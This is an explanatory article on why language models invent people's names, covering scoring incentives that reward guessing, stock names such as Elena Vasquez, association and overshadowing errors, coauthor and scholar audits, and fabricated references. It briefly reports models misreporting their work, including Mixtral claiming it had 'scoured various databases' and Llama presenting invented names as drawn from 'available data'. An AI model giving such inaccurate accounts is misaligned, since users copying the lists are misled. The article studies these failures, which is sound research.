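Developers could train models to act on these signals more cautiously, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance.

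They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Several of the tests also use a language model as the grader, and it sometimes marks a confident wrong answer as correct.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstention earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

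p − k(1 − p).

With a 3-point penalty, the 20% guess scores 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 on average, so abstaining is better. Answering is better only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 75% when k is 3. Kalai and colleagues start with a confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t) so that a model does best by answering only when it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Ordinary scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is 0.

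The rule extends to a list if each name counts as a separate answer. The chatbot that gave one correct name and four wrong ones for Professor R's students would earn 1 point under ordinary scoring, the same as if it had given only the correct name. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong name, the five names would earn 1 − 12 = −11 points, while the correct name alone would still earn 1. The best strategy is then to include only names that are more than 75% likely to be correct, which requires the model to estimate probabilities reasonably accurately. Post-training can make these estimates less accurate. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs) and less so afterward.

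Some national exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that developers state the confidence threshold for answering in a test's instructions, so that the same model can answer freely when errors matter little and hold back when they matter more. They also propose adding penalties to the main tests, because a few specialized hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

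The arithmetic proves that guessing raises a model's score, but not that scoring caused today's models to guess. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that tests do not directly cause hallucinations and only give developers an incentive to build models that guess. Instructing a model not to guess would also not be enough without changing its training. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

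### What abstention costs in correct answers

The same announcement compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone the older model is slightly ahead, despite making nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead.

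With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. A program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both. Even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so by the 75% rule it still answered far too often. The two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of abstention. The newer model answered only two percentage points fewer questions correctly, which may partly reflect its other improvements.

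Bang and colleagues made a wider comparison using 5,000 questions they generated from Wikipedia pages. The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions. The share of wrong answers and the score, which deducts one point per error, are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 9 |
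| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 20 |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but Llama 3.1 405B scores higher when errors are subtracted from correct answers. The two 70B models are the most useful pair to compare because they are the same size. The older one declined far more often, made 22 percentage points fewer errors, and gave 10 points fewer correct answers than the newer one. It therefore lost roughly one correct answer for every two errors it avoided, whereas the SimpleQA figures suggest a loss of only one for every 25.

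Refusing to answer on this test does less harm than Bang and colleagues imply. They count every refusal as false because the models had probably seen the relevant Wikipedia pages in training, but a model may have stored a fact without being able to recall it, and a refusal that replaces a wrong answer withholds nothing useful. On another of their tests, which asked about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products, refusing was always right. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 7% of the inventions as real, GPT-4o 42% and Mistral 7B 86%. Such large differences between models suggest that training strongly influences whether a model admits ignorance.

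Cheang and colleagues tested such training by teaching a model to refuse questions it had previously got wrong while keeping its correct answers. The model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated errors, because its internal state on the latter was so similar to its state when it was right. If Professor R's case is as described above, this kind of training would do more to stop models from inventing an adviser for an unknown student than to stop them from inventing students for her.

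It can be hard to measure how much useful information a model withholds by refusing to answer. In the Bielik study, Gemma-4-12B refused to identify seven famous Polish athletes, but some of those refusals may have been justified, since it was fully correct about only 7 of the 42 athletes under strict grading.

### Whether models could avoid hallucinating

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, disputing a view they trace to articles in *Nature* and *Scientific American*, among others. Their proof is the error-free database program described earlier. An obvious objection is that such a program avoids errors by being of little use. Theoretical work they cite, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, similarly shows that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail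 to produce some valid ones.

For questions about people, the second option is often acceptable, since a partial list labeled as partial misleads nobody. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear, because a model can avoid false names if it is allowed to leave out true ones. Neither side settles how many true names the model would have to omit, which depends on how well it can tell true names from false ones.

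Kalai and colleagues are optimistic about this, because judging one's own confidence takes much less computation than getting the answers right. They give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in that language. A model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be, which is harder. Naming a famous professor's students resembles the harder case, because the model knows a good deal about the professor and has to judge whether that includes the students. The 33% refusal rate on associated errors suggests that small models do this badly, at least with that training method, but it does not show that larger models or better methods would too.

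## Where the false names come from

Suppose a chatbot has begun its reply with "Professor R's doctoral students include". In most text a name follows such a phrase, so the model will almost certainly write one. It does this one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything already in the context. If the model splits "Vasquez" into two tokens, then

P(Elena Vasquez) = P(Elena) × P(Vas | Elena) × P(quez | Elena Vas),

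where the bar means "given that the reply already contains". With probabilities of 10%, 40% and 99%, the full name has about a 4% chance at the start and about a 40% chance once the model has written "Elena". No step checks whether an Elena Vasquez exists. If the model has no stored link to any student, thousands of names may each have a small probability, but it still writes one of them, and the sentence looks just like one that names a real student.

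### What narrows the choice

These probabilities can change with the field, university and country in the question, the names already listed, and the number of names requested. Jochen Voss, a blogger whom Brzozowski and Chung cite, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a software developer 100 times and got Marcus Chen every time. When Brzozowski and Chung asked the same version for one fictional expert at a time, mostly scientists and scholars, it never gave that name.

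The number of people requested also matters. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never produced the name Marcus Chen in 30 requests for one fictional expert, but did so in 30% of requests for two. There is less evidence for real people, but Zhong and colleagues found that models pad short author lists, which suggests that a request for "five students" would often yield five names even when the model can recall fewer.

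Surnames also correlate with places. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created profiles of 20,000 fictional people and varied how strongly a surname predicted attributes such as birthplace. When the link was strong, small models asked about people absent from their training tended to give the birthplace that matched the surname. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about such people did so less often as the link grew stronger, and larger models were no better. The experiment did not test whether models also use the correlation in the other direction, from a country or university to a surname, as they would when inventing a list of students. If they do, a professor in Seoul would tend to get invented students with Korean surnames, which would make them harder to doubt.

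### Guesses that depend on the person and guesses that do not

A false name can come from the model's associations with the person in the question or from its general habits in producing names. Cheang and colleagues offer the best estimate of how the two compare, because three of their four question types asked for the father, mother or spouse of a real person. The fourth asked for a birth date. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors, meaning errors that depended heavily on the subject's name, and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of the total for Llama 3 8B and 14% for Mistral 7B.

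When an answer depended on the subject, the model also concentrated its probability on a few people or things linked to that subject. Otherwise it spread the probability over many names, as one would expect of a guess.

The 16% depends on the threshold Cheang and colleagues chose, and a lower one would have moved some errors into the associated group. The share could also be higher for professors, because a professor's coauthors appear beside her on every joint paper, while most people's parents are mentioned far less often. The division between associated errors and blind guesses also does not exactly match the one between misattributed and invented names, since a blind guess can happen to be the name of a real person.

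### Real people who often appear nearby

Wang and colleagues measured how closely two names are associated by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. Suppose Professor R appears in 40 articles, her coauthor B in 30 and her student A in 5. If R and B share 20 articles, their score is 20/50, or 0.40. If R and A share 4, their score is 4/41, or about 0.10. B scores higher with R than A does, even though four of the five articles that mention A also mention R.

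Wang and colleagues applied the measure to SimpleQA, testing models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The more closely an answer was associated with the question, the higher the models' stated confidence and the more often they repeated the answer over ten attempts. True answers are often closely associated with the question too, so this pattern is not a fault in itself. However, in tests on two smaller models, standard methods of detecting wrong answers did little better than chance where the association was strongest.

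In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, and it named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer had an association score of 0.0785 with "computer scientist", and the right one had 0.0099. Wang and colleagues conclude that the association with her profession outweighed the association with her name. But the wrong answer also scored higher with her name, 0.0006 against 0.0002, so both associations favored it.

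Correlations like these cannot prove that exposure in training causes the error. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested this by controlling the exposure themselves. They start from a formula for a model that has stored what it needs and must choose between a right and a wrong person. In simplified form:

odds of the right person = (frequency of the right association / frequency of the wrong one) × (fit of the question to the right association / fit to the wrong one).

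Suppose the training text links a researcher R to her coauthor B four times as often as to her student A, and the word "student" is three times as likely in passages that link R to A as in passages that link her to B. When a question asks for R's student, the odds of A over B are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, so the coauthor is still the more likely answer.

The experiment used 50 pairs of invented people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. Three existing models received further training on these people, in which one of the shared facts appeared more often with one member of a pair than with the other. The greater the imbalance, the more that fact led the model to favor the person it had appeared with more often. On the experiment's scale, this preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to only 0.064 in Llama 3.2.

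Strong associations do not always lead to errors. Tong and colleagues also blanked out single keywords, such as a university or an award, in the two-scientist questions from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. This changed the model's preference about as much when its answer had been right as when it had been wrong. When the answer was wrong, 19.3% of keyword pairs pulled toward different people, compared with 13.7% when it was right.

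Those questions also show that a model can pick the wrong person despite having the right facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% over 2,925 questions, and many errors remained even when the model answered questions about the separate facts correctly. The prompt named both candidates, though, while a model listing R's students has to supply the names itself.

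### When a common answer displaces a rare one

An association can come entirely from the rest of the question, such as the field or the institution, rather than from the subject. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the name "knowledge overshadowing" to cases where one part of a question overrides another.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a later paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), includes several examples with people's names. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who co-wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men, and Emine Saner, a journalist. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't indicate how often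 such errors happen.

For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues trained models on pairs of statements that were alike except for one distinguishing part. Suppose the training text often names the students of Professor Q, who works in R's department and field, and seldom those of R. The error to look for is a student of Q given in answer to a question about R. Their measure is

relative hallucination rate = (how often the model gives Q's student when asked about R) / (how often it gives Q's student when asked about Q).

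If the model names Q's student 90% of the time when the question is about Q and 45% when it is about R, the rate is 0.5. In their experiments, which covered imbalances from 2:1 to 100:1, the rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the imbalance. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 would therefore raise the rate as much as going from 20:1 to 40:1. When they fine-tuned models on made-up facts in ordinary language, predictions from this pattern were off by 8% on average.

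The rate also rose when the distinguishing part was a smaller share of the question. If R's name takes up two tokens of a 12-token question, the question is 6 times as long as her name. Adding a longer description of her department might bring the question to 30 tokens, or 15 times as long as her name, which by this rule could make the error more likely. But the rule is based largely on strings of random tokens, and in a real question the added detail may point only to R.

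Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, so the result is a poor guide to the leading commercial models.

### Stock names

None of this explains why a model names a student who does not exist. The relevant evidence there is the name prior, a model's tendency to produce certain names when the question doesn't determine which to give. Brzozowski and Chung measured it by asking models for fictional people. One set of 30 prompts asked for a single expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an invented paper. A second set of 30 asked for pairs, such as two coauthors or a mentor and student, and a third asked for trios. They sampled one reply to each prompt and counted the names.

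They tested nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT versions from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most common names differed by model family. Gemini used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies to the solo prompts and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of its replies to the pair prompts. GPT's most frequent name was Elara Voss, at 23% in the version that used it most, and it was not regularly paired with any other name. Claude's most frequent name was Elena Vasquez, often paired with Marcus Chen.

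| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, solo prompts | Vasquez and Chen together, pair prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the names Vasquez and Chen appear together far more often than chance would predict. This is doubtful for Sonnet 4. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its 30 pair replies and Chen in 30%, so if the names were unrelated, they would appear together in about 18%, or five replies. They appeared together in 23%, or seven. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions, where the percentages imply 26 joint appearances against about 13 expected by chance. Part of the excess may come from prompts that happen to suit both names.

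The stock names appear less often in later versions, but the decline is uneven. Vasquez fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.5 but was back at 30% in Opus 4.5, and with 30 prompts the gap between 6% and 10% is a single reply. Brzozowski and Chung take the decline as evidence that Anthropic suppressed the names, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. Claude may also still have relied on stock names, since Brzozowski and Chung report that Priya replaced Elena as a favored first name in later versions, just as Elena Vasquez had replaced an earlier favorite, Elena Rodriguez.

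All of these prompts asked for invention, so no reply was an error. The results show that a model free to choose any name may reuse the same few, and that one name can make another more likely. They do not show how often a model would name Elena Vasquez when asked for Professor R's real students, because that question includes R's name and field, and the model can decline to answer. The word "fictional" probably matters too, since several prompts mentioned novels or screenplays and Aris Thorne sounds like a character from one. Stock names do appear in text published as fact, including author lists in research repositories, but outsiders don't know what prompts produced it. A direct test would ask about real professors whose students are on record and count how many of the wrong answers are stock names.

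### What a made-up name brings up

After writing an invented name, a model often adds details, such as a thesis topic or a later job. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) examined where such details come from in Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion weights. The method subtracts the model's internal state on one prompt from its state on another that differs mainly in the name, then lists the tokens that the difference favors most. The subtraction largely cancels what the prompts share and leaves what each name contributes.

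The prompts gave a name and a year of birth and stopped just before an invention or discovery.

| Name in the prompt | Phi-2's continuation | Tokens the name brought up |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Tesla | Tesla coil | Tesla, alternating, electric |
| Ludvig von Vogelkirche (invented) | first practical electric motor | Vog, von |
| Marie Curie | the elements polonium and radium | radio, Radiation, radioactive |
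| Helena Brandström (invented) | a new species of moth | Brand, M, H |

The real names brought up facts, while the invented ones brought up only parts of the names. The electric motor must therefore have come mostly from the rest of the sentence, which described an inventor born in 1859. Tuomi got the same result using real and invented names with the same number of tokens.

Uncertainty was a less reliable guide. Phi-2's uncertainty was almost as low for the height of Mount Silverhorn, which does not exist, as for the height of Mount Cook. The comparison, however, produced "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook and only round numbers for Silverhorn.

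Tuomi chose these pairs by hand, and the method misses any signal that is too weak to appear among the top tokens or doesn't correspond to a word. The made-up names were in the prompt, so the study does not show how a model comes to produce one. It does suggest that a plausible thesis title next to a student's name is no evidence that the student exists, since a model can generate the title from the professor's field alone.

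### The five names given for Professor R

Of the five names the chatbot listed, A was a real student. B, the coauthor, was most likely named by association, because B's name appears beside R's on their joint papers and the word "student" in the question did not outweigh that. C studied under R's colleague and fits the pattern of overshadowing. The department, the field and the word "student" all point to C, and only R's name points elsewhere.

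D and E, whom nobody can trace, probably came from the name prior, adjusted to the field and country. D may also have made E more likely, just as Marcus Chen tends to appear with Elena Vasquez. Alternatively, the model may have joined one real person's first name to another's surname. None of these experiments would distinguish such a name from a stock name.

Anyone could test these guesses by asking the chatbot the question many times without R's name, keeping the field and university. This roughly imitates what Cheang and colleagues did inside the model when they blocked information from the subject's name. If the guesses are right, B should mostly disappear, while D and E should turn up about as often as before. C might well remain too, because the department and field alone could bring up a colleague's well-known student.

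## Tests of how well models name coauthors and cited authors

In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi asked three models to name researchers' coauthors, a question very like the one about Professor R's students. They found that models recall more coauthors of highly cited researchers than of little-cited ones. Their results show much less clearly how many of the names were right.

### Coauthor lists for 1,596 researchers

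Kalhor and Mashhadi sampled researchers who had a Google Scholar profile and more than 100 citations. For each combination of ten fields and eight world regions, they picked ten people from the most cited quarter and ten from the least cited quarter. They excluded four of these 1,600 people because OpenAlex, an open database of publications, returned nothing for them.

The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, all without web search. The prompt gave the researcher's name and field and asked for the full names of up to N "top coauthors", where N was the number of coauthors on the researcher's Google Scholar profile. N therefore gave the models a clue to the right length of the list, which someone asking for Professor R's students would rarely supply.

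The score for each reply depends only on surnames:

score = (reference surnames that match a surname in the reply) / (number of coauthors in the reference list).

The score is a form of recall. The two reference lists, from Google Scholar and OpenAlex, overlap very little. Google Scholar profiles show about 15 coauthors on average, whom the researchers have confirmed themselves, while OpenAlex has about 172. To allow for this difference, the OpenAlex score uses the smaller of the two counts as its denominator.

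Suppose a researcher has 15 coauthors on Google Scholar and 172 in OpenAlex, and the model lists 15 names. If three match on Google Scholar, the score is 3/15, or 0.20. If eight match in OpenAlex, the score is 8/15, or 0.53, although the model has named fewer than 5% of the OpenAlex coauthors. When a model gives as many names as the prompt allows, the OpenAlex score is therefore closer to precision than recall.

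The table gives average scores under two rules for matching surnames. The study's main results use the loose rule, which requires a similarity above 0.6. The strict rule requires a similarity above 0.9.

| Model | Reference list | Highly cited, loose | Less cited, loose | Highly cited, strict | Less cited, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAlex | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Google Scholar | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
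| Mixtral 8x7B | OpenAlex | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Google Scholar | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Scout | OpenAlex | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Google Scholar | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

### How far to trust the scores

Similarity depends on how many letters must change to turn one surname into the other. Zhang and Zheng differ in one letter out of five, which gives a similarity of 0.8, so the loose rule treats them as the same name, as it does Wang and Yang. Kalhor and Mashhadi chose 0.6 to allow for accents and variant spellings, and they say that higher thresholds miss genuine matches. Such misses must explain some of the drop under the strict rule, but the drop is large. DeepSeek R1's OpenAlex score falls from 0.70 to 0.33 for highly cited researchers and from 0.35 to 0.10 for the others. The score for highly cited researchers is twice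 that of the others under the loose rule and more than three times under the strict one, so the main finding holds up better than the scores.

Even an exact match proves little, because many people share a surname. In one reply printed in the paper, Llama 4 Scout listed 18 "possible co-authors", then added that the names were "randomly generated" and might not be real collaborators. Nine of the 18 had the surname Wang or Zhang. For a researcher in China with 172 coauthors, both surnames would very likely match, even if the model had made up every person on the list. The study includes no scores for random lists of common surnames from each researcher's country, which would show how much of a model's score comes from coincidence.

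The 18 names did not affect the results, because Kalhor and Mashhadi removed refusals and lists that their reference data did not support. They do not say how many replies they removed, so the study gives no rate of invention. The number must be large for Llama 4 Scout. Its average OpenAlex score is 0.49 for highly cited researchers, 0.32 for the rest, and 0.44 overall. The two groups started out equal in size, but an overall average of 0.44 requires about 70% of the scored lists to belong to highly cited researchers. More than half of Llama's replies about less cited researchers are therefore probably missing. If most of those were refusals or made-up lists, the table overstates how well the model names these people's coauthors.

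The removed replies also suggest what models write when they have to fill a list but have no names to recall. Mixtral's "made-up example" began with John Doe and Jane Smith, then gave one name for each letter of the alphabet, from Alice Johnson to Zachary Thompson. Other lists suit a particular place. Mixtral filled one with Portuguese names, and Llama listed mostly Arabic names for a researcher with an Arabic name. Llama's reply attributed that list to "available data", trailed off into stray initials, and only then stated that the data was simulated. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a warning can come after the names, where a user who copies the list will lose it. A program could easily lose it too, and the prompt asked for names separated by slashes, a format that suits programs.

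Some of the refusals also contained falsehoods. Mixtral wrote that it had "scoured various databases", although it could not search. It also refused to list one researcher's coauthors on the grounds that he was a journalist and video game critic, presumably confusing him with someone of the same name.

With OpenAlex as the reference, DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral did significantly better on highly cited researchers in every field and region. With Google Scholar as the reference, DeepSeek showed no significant gap in clinical medicine, which Kalhor and Mashhadi take as a sign of more equal representation. It may only reflect the generally low Google Scholar scores, which leave little room for a gap. Larger models did not always do better. DeepSeek R1, by far the largest, did best, but Mixtral beat the larger Llama 4 Scout. This may be because Llama gave fewer names than the prompt allowed, and a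 short list lowers recall even if every name on it is right.

*Remembering Unequally* also summarizes an earlier study by the same researchers, who had models build networks of coauthors and compared those networks with Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They found no evidence of gender bias, but the models produced too many Asian and White names and were more accurate about researchers from those groups.

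### Whether recommended scholars exist

A name that doesn't match any coauthor may still belong to a real scientist. Audits of scholar recommendations check whether the named scientists are real, but most of their prompts ask for people in a certain field or at a certain career stage, not for people connected to a particular person.

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models (models whose weights anyone can download) for lists of physicists three times a day for a month. Some prompts asked for the most influential physicists, specialists in a field, people active in a given decade, or early-career or senior researchers. Others asked for "statistical twins" of a named person, who are physicists with a similar record. The researchers looked for each name in the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS). For most models, over 80%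 of the names belonged to real physicists when prompts asked about influence, field or decade, but the share was lower for career stage and twins. Names that matched nobody were especially common in lists of 100 people, lists of early-career researchers, and lists of specialists in physics education, a small field.

For the lists by field, Barolo and colleagues also asked for a paper by each person and its DOI, the article's permanent identifier. Google's Gemma 2 gave the same DOI for everyone it listed in physics education, and it did not lead to a real publication. Asking a model to support a name with a paper may only add a second false statement.

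In a sequel also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) extended the audit to 22 models and checked more closely whether the people named fit the request. The table shows five of the models. The first column averages over all kinds of request, and each of the others covers only requests that specified a field, decade or career stage.

| Model | Real author | Right field | Right decade | Right career stage |
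|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 65% | 72% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 48% | 75% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 39% | 75% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 37% | 67% | 42% |
| Qwen3 30B | 63% | 50% | 70% | 49% |

The table includes the highest and lowest shares of real authors among the 22 models. Most models named physicists who exist far more often than physicists who met the stated condition. Many of their errors therefore resemble misattributed names. The career-stage scoring is somewhat harsh, because Espín-Noboa and Méndez counted people with up to 10 years of publications as early-career and those with at least 20 as senior, so anyone in between matched neither category.

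The share of real authors can be wrong in either direction. A name counts as real if it closely resembles that of any author in the database, so an invented Wei Chen would pass because real physicists have that name. But a real physicist who never published in an APS journal would fail.

Models also padded long lists by repeating names. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for 100 physicists, 18% of the entries on a typical list repeated an earlier name, while lists of five had almost no repeats. This repetition is less harmful than the false names Zhong and colleagues saw models add to short author lists.

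The requests for "twins" are the closest to asking about someone's associates, because they start from a named person. When given a randomly chosen male physicist with a Spanish name, all the Llama models that Barolo and colleagues tested suggested people with Latino names. Models often matched the apparent ethnicity or nationality of the person in the prompt, whether or not the match was accurate. This supports the idea that models choose surnames to suit the person in the question better than the experiment with fictional profiles does.

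Many models also answered when the request made no sense. Espín-Noboa and Méndez got a usable list in about half of the cases when the named person was a politician or did not exist, compared with 97% for famous scientists. The models had up to three attempts, so these rates overstate how often they would answer on a first request. Still, models evidently do not always refuse when given an unfamiliar name, at least when the prompt requires a list in a fixed format.

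Espín-Noboa and Méndez gave two Gemini models web search and found that it only slightly increased, if at all, the share of suggested people who were real. About 90% of the suggestions were already real without it. Location mattered more in a third paper titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, in which Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models in six disciplines. The lists included fewer real scholars when the prompt mentioned South Africa. When it mentioned Japan, most of the listed scholars were real, but the lists skewed toward the most productive. Gaps in the reference database, Semantic Scholar, could account for part of the difference between the two countries.

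A low accuracy figure in this kind of study doesn't always mean the model invented its answers. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked models for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI and reported a precision of 15.2% for ChatGPT-4o and 20% for Claude. But they counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, even if it was real.

### False authors in published references

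References in scientific papers show which false names people who use the models fail to catch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of formatting errors or obscure venues, so the researchers counted only failures above the rate from before language models came into wide use.

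By August 2025 this excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology server, to 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. For all of 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 nonexistent references in the four collections. They call this conservative because their matching allows for small errors in titles, but the figure assumes the trend up to August continued through December. The method cannot identify which references a model invented, but the excess was higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

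Zhao and colleagues also looked up the authors named in references on the preprint server arXiv. Authors in nonexistent references were 22.2% less likely than those in ordinary references to match a real researcher's profile. If 90% of authors in ordinary references have a matching profile, for example, about 70% of those in nonexistent ones would. Most of the names could therefore belong to real people who did not write the work in question. The real people falsely credited had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. Models in the recommendation audits similarly favored established scientists.

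Few of these errors disappear before publication. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their PubMed Central versions and estimate that 85.3% of the false references survived. Google Scholar now has entries for a growing number of works that exist only as citations in other papers. Someone who looks up a false pairing of author and title may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm it.

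The audit checks titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passes as valid. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined far fewer references but also checked authors. The sample was 50 survey papers, mostly about language models, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Among 9,012 checkable references, İlter found 13 fabrications, or 0.14%. Nine combined elements of a real work with wrong or invented authors, usually under an altered title. İlter found no trace of the other four.

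One of the nine entries lists Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen as coauthors of a paper that closely resembles a real one by Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. Comparing surnames, as *Remembering Unequally* does, would count both names as correct. Other entries credit one real AI system to George Smith and Lisa Huang and another to Peter Johnson and Emily Davis. (An Emily Davis also appears in one of the coauthor lists that Mixtral made up, but the name is common enough for this to be chance.) The same two invented coauthors appear together in two references in one survey.

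İlter considers these repeated and generic names hard to explain as human mistakes but does not treat them as proof that a model wrote the references. Wrong author names can also have ordinary causes. One survey credits an article in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", which seems to come from the credit for its illustrator, Paweł Jońca. İlter suspects that faulty automatic metadata caused this error and did not count the reference as a fabrication.

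Automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine mixed references, mostly because the altered titles kept the search from finding the real work. The first version of İlter's paper made the opposite mistake. It reported that 17% of citations led nowhere, but the software had garbled titles and identifiers when it extracted them from PDF files, and none of the 939 flagged citations turned out to be a fabrication. The revised figure also has weaknesses, since İlter judged the doubtful cases with help from Claude and without a second reviewer, and 11 of the 13 fabrications come from two papers.

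Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models generated references directly, and between 19.9% and 91.4% of those references were false. Rates in preprints and journal articles are below 2%, but people choose many of those references without a model and catch some of the model's errors, so the low rates don't mean that models rarely invent authors.

### Doctoral students and alumni

None of these studies asked a model to list a professor's doctoral students or a laboratory's alumni. Models would probably score lower on such lists than on coauthors, because fewer sources record who supervised whom than who wrote papers together. A model that listed Professor R's coauthors instead would name some of her students, but also colleagues who never studied under her. Judging by the recommendation audits, such errors, in which the person is real but the relation is wrong, could outnumber invented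 names.

To find out, researchers would need to study professors whose complete lists of students are on record, and compare full names. They would also need to count wrong roles, other misattributed names, invented names and refusals separately. Most importantly, they should keep the kinds of reply that Kalhor and Mashhadi removed, because a list described as random in the same reply is the clearest case of invention.

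## Error rates in biographies and questions about people

Several tests ask models for a biography or a single fact about a person, and developers usually publish the result as a "hallucination rate". The term covers several fractions, so the same replies can look good or bad depending on which fraction a test uses.

### Errors per question, per claim and per biography

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for short biographies of five professors. Each biography makes ten factual claims, one of which names the professor's doctoral adviser.

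| Biography | Wrong claims out of ten | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 2 | 0 | Correct |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 5 | 3 | Correct |

Five of the 50 claims are wrong, so the error rate per claim is 10%. Three of the five biographies contain at least one error, so the error rate per biography is 60%. If the chatbot were asked only to name each professor's adviser, and gave the same five names, the error rate per question would be 20%.

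The rate per biography also depends on length. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, a biography with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a biography with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a biography with fifty has a 64% chance. Real errors probably cluster, as in biography 5, because a model with little information about someone tends to get several things wrong. Fewer biographies will then contain an error than this calculation predicts.

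The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main has a 26% lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o and 44% fewer replies with a major error. Part of that difference arises because the per-claim figure includes minor errors and the per-reply figure doesn't.

When a chatbot refuses some questions, its error rate also depends on whether those questions are counted. If the chatbot had named only three of the five advisers, refused to name the other two, and got one name wrong, its error rate would be 20% across all five questions but 33% across the three it answered.

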